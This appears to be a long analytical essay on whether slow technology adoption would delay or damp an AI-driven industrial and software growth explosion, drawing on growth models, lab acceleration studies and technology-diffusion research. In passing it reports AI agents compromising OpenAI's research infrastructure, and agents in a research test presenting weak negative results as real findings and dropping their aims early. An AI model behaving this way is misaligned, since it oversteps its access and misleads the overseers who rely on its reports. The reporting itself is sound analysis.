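This stage matters for adoption lags because it needs no robots, only phones and willing workers. But a tenfold gain looks much too high. The three gains overlap, since well-run firms tend to employ good workers. Twice as many workers would also need enough equipment to use, and by the technical post's figures, running every US plant every hour of the week would only a little more than double the rate at which the economy could grow. Binder's own allowance for better management is far smaller. He finds that a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one, and he assumes AI could close only a third of the gap between good and bad plants. A gain of two or three times seems easier to defend, and it would still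 be one of the largest in industrial history.

In the autonomous stage, robots and other machines would make more robots and machines without human labour. A network of factories would do this collectively, rather than each robot copying itself. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar's main text suggests that a self-copying stock would double in about a year, but their appendix concludes that it would take "a few years" in the real world, which makes the one-year estimate less certain.

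They expect the doublings to speed up because production costs fall as manufacturers make more. Based on other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings each time, starting from a doubling time of one year, the first three would take a year each, the next three half a year each, and the three after that a quarter of a year each. Any number of doublings would then take less than six years in total. No real process can keep doubling that way, so something else has to set the limit. They use biology to estimate that limit in their third stage, *nanotechnology* (machines built at a very small scale). Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This stage is speculation about technology that does not exist, and the argument that slow adoption only delays an industrial expansion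 does not depend on it.

Forethought expects the expansion to start later and more slowly in physical industry than in software, for several reasons. Records of office work are plentiful, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robots take one to four years. And a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, while one that has designed a perfect robot will need years to build millions of them. Forethought therefore already forecasts an adoption lag in physical industry, but disputes that it would be long.

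### What the argument assumes

Binder thinks slow diffusion would "at worst" delay the explosion, partly because he expects AGI to spread more like skilled workers arriving in a country than like cars or trains. He also notes that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. He says this applies particularly to software. That qualification matters because AGI in a factory would also need robots, which someone has to order, install and make safe.

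The larger question is whether Binder's conditions would ever hold. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but do little to establish how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder comes close to agreeing when he writes in the technical post that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

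The case starts with AI that can do all cognitive work. Binder says that current systems are not close to this, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. In a September 2026 working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues modelled three scenarios up to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by that year and GDP grows by 15% annually, which would be extraordinary by historical standards. But Binder's arithmetic applies only when people have almost nothing left to do, and in this scenario they would still do more than half of today's cognitive work.

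The robots also have to be good enough. Replying to readers in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said he was assuming that the research needed to create AI and robotic workers was finished, and that running them took about as much computing as a human brain does. He accepted that if it took a thousand times as much, the cost could be a strong drag on growth, though he expected it to fall quickly. So any years engineers spend making a reliable robot hand, or collecting the data to train it, are part of the delay. Those years would not slow the later growth, but they could be most of what people alive at the time experienced.

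Expansion also depends on investment. Binder solves for the path that a central planner would choose, sending each industry's output wherever growth is fastest, but real investors need to expect a buyer. One reader reasonably asked who would be buying a car every other day. In a partial answer, Binder writes that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for a little over three doublings. After that, growth would depend on people who wanted more factories for their own sake, or for power over rivals. Binder thinks rivalry would be enough to sustain it. If two countries start equal, both able to grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first is about twice the size of the second after two years.

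The last condition is that governments allow the build-out. Binder expects regulation to slow it but thinks stopping it would be very hard, because if one US state banned the robots, the factories would move next door. Forethought's summary of the interview makes the stronger claim that roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. The calculation supports this only for regulation that slows building. In the technical post, the economy still doubles in about a year and a half even if structures typically wait two years before coming into use. The calculation doesn't cover bans or limits on land and emissions. Moving next door would also be harder than it sounds, because Binder's growth rate is for a closed economy containing every industry from ore to machine tools. A single permissive state or small country would have to import most of what those industries make from neighbours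 that might refuse to sell. The argument is much stronger for a country the size of China, Binder's other example.

### One task in twenty

If AI and robots could do nineteen of every twenty tasks, the weak-link argument implies that the remaining task, still done by people, would limit production. Binder replies that the people freed from the other nineteen could all move to that one, so production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the last task by then.

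The arithmetic is right, and it generalises. If people are still needed for a share h of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/h before labour runs out. When h is one-twentieth, output can double about 4.3 times, which would take roughly nine years on Binder's own transition figures. But when h is one-quarter, output can grow only fourfold, and when h is one-half, which is close to the extreme scenario for 2030, it can only double. This explains much of why economists and Binder get such different numbers from similar premises. In an early draft of their paper, Jones and Tonetti found that automation would leave output only 4% higher in 2040 than otherwise, because people in their model keep doing many of the tasks for decades. Binder's analysis starts when people are needed for very few tasks.

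His reply also treats workers as interchangeable. If the remaining task were rewiring old buildings, accountants and drivers would have to retrain as electricians, which takes years, and some never would. The effect on growth depends on which task is left. *We Won't be Missed*, a 2025 chapter on work under AGI, distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. If people kept only babysitting and singing, to use Binder's examples, robot factories would grow just as fast, but if they kept the final safety check on every new power station, the twentyfold ceiling would apply in full.

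*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes a more general objection. It criticizes earlier models of the same family, in which doubling all the machines exactly doubles output. The essay calls this a knife-edge condition because, if returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows to an ordinary pace.

How soon diminishing returns slow growth depends on how strong they are. Suppose that output rises with capital K as K^0.95, slightly less than proportionally. If firms keep reinvesting the same share and we ignore wear, the growth rate after a twentyfold expansion is still 86% of what it was at the start. With K^0.7 it is 41%. So only strongly diminishing returns would support the slow-growth forecast within any period that matters here. Their most likely cause is a shortage of raw materials, which Binder checks for.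 He finds metals plentiful enough, but a fourfold expansion of the capital stock would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels or nuclear plants gives doubling times of about a year and a half if factories run around the clock, before any construction delays. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was not nearly enough after a reader objected.

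### When the lag comes back

All of this treats the adoption lag as something firms get through once. Some lags recur, because every new plant needs its own building, grid connection and period of testing, and the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a small model of what happens then. Machines produce new machines at a rate r, but each new one waits for a time L before it starts work. The growth rate g then has to satisfy

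g = r × e^(−gL).

The exponential appears because the machines that come into use today were ordered L years ago, when the economy was smaller. If L is short compared with the doubling time, g is close to r, but if L is as long as the doubling time or longer, it largely determines g. For example, r could be 0.8 a year, roughly Binder's rate for plants running around the clock.

| Wait before each new machine starts work | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
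|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 |

*An illustration using the formula above.*

A five-year lag only delays growth if it occurs once, but it dampens growth if it recurs with every generation of machines. An economy that faces the lag once and then grows at the full rate r has about 160,000 times as many machines after 20 years, if nothing else runs out. An economy that faces it with every generation has about 120 times as many. Doubling r through better technology would raise the second economy's growth rate only from 0.24 to 0.32 per year. Even without that improvement, the second economy doubles about every three years.

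The delay from teaching an AI to run a plant probably would not fully recur at each new plant, because a company could copy what it had already learned. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect more of that learning to start afresh in each organisation, and this is one disagreement between the two sides that could be checked by observation. Construction and commissioning delays certainly recur. Binder notes that concrete needs time to harden and that a new chip factory needs time to raise the share of its chips that work, however clever the management. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

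Permitting also recurs with each new plant, and it is the part of the delay that governments control. Binder's faster scenarios assume that AGI eliminates regulatory time. A government that wanted to slow an industrial expansion without forbidding it would slow it far more by requiring a five-year review of each new plant than by imposing a single five-year moratorium, because the moratorium would only delay the expansion by five years, while the reviews would cut its growth rate by 70%.

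## The case that automation inside AI companies escapes the lag

An AI company usually needs no government approval to give its newest model to its own researchers, whereas a government can slow the building of robot factories by reviewing every new plant. Most of the practical obstacles to adoption are missing too. The people who build the tool also use it, so they notice faults at once and can fix them without waiting for a customer to complain. Their work is code, data and experiments, all on computers, so nobody has to rebuild a factory first. Much of it is also easy to check, because they can measure whether a change makes a training program run faster.

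Narayanan and Kapoor argue that products develop slowly where errors are harmful and the work is hard to simulate. Neither condition holds in most AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only some computer time.

### Adoption inside the laboratories

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At the start of 2026, the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents, AI programs that write and run code over many steps. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than people in the research organisation worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

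Running time is not the same as useful work, but OpenAI clearly uses AI far more intensively than American workers as a whole did in 2024, when generative AI accounted for a few per cent of work hours. Most of the increase at OpenAI happened within a few months.

Adoption was uneven even inside the laboratory. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of agents a day, over ten times the median. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that a few people are comfortable managing many agents while most use them sparingly. The laboratory therefore has its own adoption lag, though it is short.

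The effect on research is harder to measure. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as these counts. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

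### When does the loop speed up?

Quick adoption makes research faster, but whether research then keeps getting faster depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reduces this to whether doubling research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality.

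Researchers use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from a given set of chips. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

- Each further doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because good ideas get harder to find.
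- Each doubling also lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research goes twice as fast.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, done at twice the speed, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long. This ratio is 0.89 when r is 1.2, so progress accelerates, and 1.19 when r is 0.8, so progress slows.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
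|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.1 years |

*An illustration in which the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.*

Growth in the early years looks much the same whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1, though people often treat 1 as a sharp dividing line. The first three doublings take about 11 months if r is 1.2 and about 14 months if it is 0.8, a gap that an observer could easily miss. Even at 0.8, where growth slows over time, a thousandfold gain takes just over eight years, which is quick by the standards of factories.

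In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson used evidence on how fast past research improved AI algorithms, and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and 80,000 Hours says in its summary of them that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it.

These estimates are weaker than their number suggests. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, models the loop in more detail, but they acknowledge in the Effective Altruism Forum version that both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The 2024 estimates cover a period when AI companies were adding researchers and chips together, so it is hard to tell how much progress the researchers would have made without the chips. Also, r cannot stay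 constant forever, because algorithms must eventually approach some limit, so Davidson and Houlden's model includes the distance to that limit. It also includes the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel.

According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson thought in March 2025 that the most likely result was three years of AI progress in a single year, and that ten years' worth was possible. At the recent rate of improvement, three years of progress would let a company go from running 10 million digital workers to about 270 million on the same chips.

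Training a large model from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. Both could slow the loop even if r is high. Eth and Davidson think companies could find ways around these obstacles. But in the faster rows of the table, the later doublings take only weeks. There would be no time to train a new model for each, so the gains would have to come from improving existing models or running them more cheaply.

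The shortage of computing power for experiments matters more. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Each stage's strength is the percentage rise in its output for a 1% rise in its input. The loop accelerates only if the three strengths multiply to more than 1. In the table above, the first two are both set to 1. If scarce computing power halved the strength of the second stage, r, the strength of the third, would have to be above 2 for the loop to accelerate.

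All of this concerns the loop that needs no new chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes it from two loops that depend on factories, one in which AI improves chip designs and another in which it increases chip production.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best direct evidence so far comes from the evaluation group METR, which spent eleven weeks studying research inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Few people had expected this. One well-known forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a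 speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which would mean AI alone raised the pace of progress by roughly 70%. But the estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

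In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument about its own research and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also had internal performance data, but readers can check little of it because, as the evaluators disclose, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

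The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that speedup to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount a year later, perhaps because of the same kind of training. Each company would then have sped up only once, whereas a feedback loop would keep speeding up progress.

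Other data are consistent with a gain tied to particular training methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places the acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and finds no acceleration on one of its four measures. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training had not focused on those conditions.

Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The doubling doesn't test the milder view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He also argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should conclude that research effort has become more productive, unless hiring or the growth of computing for experiments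 also sped up. This inference is weaker if nostalgebraist is right, because the speed-up from a new training method can be temporary. Davidson thinks the question of an accelerating loop "could still go either way."

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second body of evidence appeared in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of *pretraining loss* in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to solve problems or act as an assistant. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms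 of these probabilities for every word in a text.

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40%, and then to 47%.

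*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and under five months at the new one.

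That ratio is large partly because loss had barely been falling before. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The gains in those years came mostly from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure.

A simple alternative explanation involves no feedback loop. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small.

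Broader measures don't show the same break. METR's researchers offered a hypothesis for why on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better need not score proportionately higher on benchmarks. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic and lists the fact that loss leaves out later training as one of its drawbacks as a measure.

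The loss data are strong evidence that pretraining is improving quickly again, but only weakly suggest that AI is the cause. Pachocki's own claim about AI's role concerns the future. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

### Naam's objection

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps improve AI but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure of strength works like r, where 1 is the threshold, the current loop would be at 0.1 to 0.2. On fixed chips, each doubling would then take at least 16 times as long as the last, and progress would soon almost stop.

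Naam still expects very rapid progress, because AI companies keep adding resources. He argues that as the easy discoveries run out, holding the pace steady takes exponentially more chips and researchers, and may also require better AI. If so, a laboratory could hand a lot of work to AI and see little acceleration, because the extra labour would go into harder problems.

This is a serious argument, and the fact that agents now work more hours than people at OpenAI doesn't refute it. But Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and that claim is harder to defend now that METR's study and OpenAI's loss record have come out. If the pace at Anthropic really has doubled without faster growth in training compute, AI has more than offset the growing difficulty of research, at least for a year. The estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, since a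 single doubling is compatible with steep diminishing returns.

Noah Smith, the blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much, because he expects AI to surpass people at most things by 2040 with or without a runaway loop. The slow rows of the table partly support him. But the difference between two years and eight years matters a lot to anyone trying to prepare.

### Can agents do research that nobody can score?

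The loop in the table assumes that AI does all the research, including the parts with no automatic test of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and internet access to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the results.

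The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

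Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Reviewer bias less easily explains why the agents stopped early, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run with different software on one of the questions, repeated nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly. If newer agents pass, the objection will weaken quickly.

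The test also demands more of the agents than a laboratory needs for a speed-up. Nobody corrected them for six days, whereas OpenAI's researchers step in often. The result is therefore consistent with a doubling of pace in which people still choose the direction, but it is evidence against reading the table as a description of today's laboratories.

### Lags inside a laboratory

AI companies have bottlenecks of their own because people still decide what to do. When OpenAI sorted its agents' work into phases of research, such as deciding what to do, building code and analysing results, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and to limit progress,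 which is Jones's weak-link argument applied to a single company. If choosing and checking took a fifth of the time on every project, and agents did the rest instantly, projects would finish only five times as fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these bottlenecks to last. Whether they do depends largely on whether the training that improved coding also improves judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI can test this without waiting for outside customers, so this lag could shrink faster than one that depends on thousands of separate firms.

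Safety work causes another kind of delay. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Errors in AI research can therefore be more disruptive than a failed experiment. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident companies are that they can monitor their models.

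Such restrictions may slow one model more than they slow the company. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking ability. The following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in one category of training fell by 59%, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and commit not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would be harder to get around by switching models, but companies would have to adopt them voluntarily and could drop them.

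## How long past technologies took to be adopted

AI companies can put a new model to work within days, but factories, building sites and power stations change more slowly. The arguments for damping and for delay both depend on how much more slowly. Economists' best-known estimate, based on technologies of the past two centuries, is that the average country starts using a technology about four decades after its invention. This average is a poor guide to AI, because most of the countries and many of the technologies behind it have little to do with an AI takeoff. Some of the underlying figures are more useful.

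### Three estimates of about forty years

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships to the internet, and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, added solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. It found an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies, again in 139 countries.

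Lags vary widely around these averages. In Comin and Mestieri's results, one lag in ten is 8 years or shorter and one in ten is 82 years or longer. The long lags pull the average above the median, which is 37 years.

The agreement among the three averages is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three teams took most of their data from the same historical database, CHAT, and applied closely related models to many of the same technologies. They also chose technologies that had spread widely, so the averages exclude those that failed to catch on.

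### Reading a lag off a curve

For most technologies, nobody recorded the year each country first used them. The database instead has yearly quantities, such as tonnes of steel from a given type of furnace or the number of telephones in use. Economists infer that year from the shape of the series.

When Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, plotted the logarithm of electricity output for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya, the four lines looked like copies of one curve that someone had slid around the page. Each rose steeply at first and then flattened. A simple formula for such a curve is

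log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − v − D),

where t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The full version also adjusts for income, because richer countries buy more of most things.

The parameter a represents intensity of use, and a higher value lifts the whole curve without changing its shape. A longer lag D shifts the curve to the right, which changes how sharply it bends in any given year. The last term adds c / (t − v − D) to the yearly growth rate, an amount that is large just after a technology arrives and then shrinks. If c is 1, this term would add 10% growth a year in 1950 for a country that started in 1940, and 2.5% for one that started in 1910. Economists can therefore tell from the two growth rates which country started later, even if it already uses more of the technology.

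The economists first estimate b and c from the countries with the best records. Comin and Hobijn used the United States alone, while Comin and Mestieri added Britain and France. Both pairs then assume that b and c are the same everywhere and find the values of a and D that best fit each remaining country. They discard any result that puts adoption well before the invention or leaves the date very uncertain.

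Steamships show how the model separates late adoption from low use. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), dates the invention to 1788, when an American took out the first US patent on a steamboat. It estimates adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan had more steamship tonnage than Argentina, but its tonnage curve was steeper, so the model estimates a later start and a higher intensity of use for Japan.

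A simpler comparison, which needs no model, is to find the year when the United States last had another country's current level of use. Fink and colleagues note that Vietnam reached the 1980 US level of computer use in 1994, a gap of 14 years. According to Comin and Mestieri's 2014 survey, Uruguay generated as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949. Economists call this gap a *usage lag*, and it reflects both a late start and low intensity of use. Uruguay could have built its first power station in the same year as the United States and still have been 41 years behind in 1990, because it generated less electricity per person. So Vietnam's 14-year gap is not an adoption lag, although people could easily quote it as one.

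### How far to trust the dates

The estimated adoption lags can be wrong even where historians know the true date. The Comin and Hobijn draft estimates an average lag of 57 years for electricity and an American lag 37 years shorter, or 20 years. But it dates the invention of electric power to 1882 because the first commercial power station opened in New York that year, so by its own definition the American lag was zero.

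British railways are a worse case. The draft dates railways to 1825, when the first regular service for both goods and passengers began in the north of England. Yet it estimates a lag for British passenger railways five years longer than the world average of 101 years, which would put their arrival around 1931. This is probably because the British figures begin too late to include the steep part of the curve. Comin and Mestieri later used Germany instead of Britain to estimate the common curve for railways, because they had no data on Britain's early years.

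It is safer to read an estimated lag as marking when a country's adoption curve appears to start. An error of ten or twenty years matters little when comparing Nigeria with the United States, but a great deal when forecasting what a leading country will do with AI.

Comin and Hobijn also discarded about a third of their results. They explain that some data series were too noisy to show a bend, others covered civil wars or decolonisation, and many began long after the technology had arrived. Fink and colleagues discarded 43% overall, and kept only 23 of 110 countries for second-generation mobile networks and 20 of 117 for fertiliser.

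### Counting adopters

An older method avoids these problems by measuring what share of an industry has adopted a technology. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches recorded the share of corn acreage in American states that farmers had planted with hybrid seed. The shares followed S-shaped curves, which he described by when adoption began, how fast it spread and the share at which it stopped. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield did the same for twelve innovations in coal, iron and steel, brewing and railways. Fink and colleagues point out that a farmer could switch to hybrid corn by buying different seed, but most of Mansfield's firms had to invest in new equipment before they saw any saving. An AI system that runs a factory is much closer to Mansfield's cases.

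Griliches and Mansfield measured how long a technology takes to spread among its possible users once some of them have it, while the cross-country studies measure how long it takes to arrive in a country. A forecaster needs both. Counting adopters requires records of individual firms or farms, so after half a century of research, economists had done it for only a limited number of technologies and countries. These counts also don't show how much each adopter uses the technology.

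The adoption curve changes shape when it includes intensity of use. The logistic curve fitted the quantity in use badly in 53% of the 3,921 country-technology combinations that economists could test, according to Comin and Mestieri's survey. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) had reached the same conclusion with about 115 technologies. The S-curve describes reasonably well how many firms have a technology, but total use can keep growing long after every firm has it.

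Economists have two main explanations for the slow start of an S-curve. In one, firms hold back because they don't know enough about the technology, and they learn mostly from firms that already use it. In the other, firms know about it but differ in what it would cost them and what they would gain, so each adopts it only once the gain exceeds the cost. If lack of knowledge is the obstacle, AI should spread quickly, since every manufacturer has heard of it. If the obstacle is the price of refitting a plant, publicity won't help much, and adoption will depend on the falling cost of robots and the age of the machines they would replace.

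Genetically modified crops are a modern counterpart to hybrid corn. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, American farmers took about ten years to plant 80% of their cotton land with modified varieties, and South African farmers took five, partly because of a simpler approval process. But a modified crop takes 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval, so the whole process took decades, even though farmers could buy the seed by the sack and most of them wanted it.

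### Are lags getting shorter?

All the studies find that newer technologies arrive sooner. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented, and that the trend was about the same before and after 1950. Comin and colleagues measured how quickly lagging countries close the gap, and found that they did so three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

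The abstract of the Fink and colleagues paper describes a sharper change, with lags falling from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. The 15-year figure doesn't match the paper's results. Only two technologies in the sample date from after 2000, the third and fourth generations of mobile network, and their average lags are 7 and 2 years. Fifteen is close to the average for all the sample's technologies invented since 1950, which works out at about 17 years, so the abstract probably gives the wrong starting date.

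A more serious problem is that the data can only include short lags for recent technologies. Fourth-generation mobile networks came into commercial use in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no recorded lag can exceed 14 years. A country that starts using them in 2030 will raise the average, but it is missing from the data for now.

The effect is visible in the Comin and Hobijn draft, where the longest estimated lags for three recent technologies are about as long as the data allowed. The data end in 2003, and Comin and Hobijn required more than ten yearly observations for each country, which rules out lags longer than about 20 years for a technology from 1973. The 99th percentile of their estimates is 20 years for mobile phones and 19 for personal computers, both from 1973. For the internet, which they date from 1983, the limit is about 10 years and the 99th percentile is 11.

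None of the three teams corrects for countries that have yet to adopt a technology. Comin and Hobijn warn of a related problem: data on older technologies are often missing for poor countries, which may make those countries look quicker to adopt than they were. Comin and Mestieri report seven alternative versions of their estimates, varying such things as the shape of the curve and the effect of income, but none includes this correction.

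The shortening is probably still real, because lags also fell steeply among nineteenth-century technologies, which have had more than a hundred years to reach everyone. In Fink and colleagues' results, the average lag fell from 119 years for steamships to 49 for electricity. But lags fell more slowly in the 17 richest countries, which matter most for AI and had adopted nearly everything by the time the data ended. There, lags shrank by about 0.7% for each year that the invention date moved forward, which halves them about once a century. In the other countries they shrank by more than 1% a year, and part of that faster fall must come from the missing late adopters. The two trends, if extended, cross at about 1980, after which poor countries would be adopting new technologies sooner than rich ones, which is hard to believe for most industrial machinery.

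Extending the rich-country trend to a technology invented in 2020 gives an adoption lag of 8 to 10 years. But the date of invention explains only about a quarter of the variation in rich countries' lags, so the lag for any particular technology could be very different.

### Machinery in the leading countries

If Binder is right that one large economy could start an industrial explosion by itself, the adoption lag that matters for a takeoff is the one in the first large economy to adopt, not the average across countries. The kind of technology matters too, as the results for production equipment and energy show.

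| Technology | Invention | Average lag | Earliest tenth of countries | Slowest tenth of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessemer and open-hearth steel | 1855 | 66 | 12 or less | 105 or more |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 or less | 71 or more |
| Electric arc furnace | 1907 | 48 | 25 or less | 65 or more |
| Synthetic fibre | 1924 | 37 | 28 or less | 41 or more |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 | 7 or less | 24 or more |
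| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 or less | 65 or more |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 13 or less | 33 or more |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 or less | 17 or more |

*Lags in years, from Fink and colleagues.*

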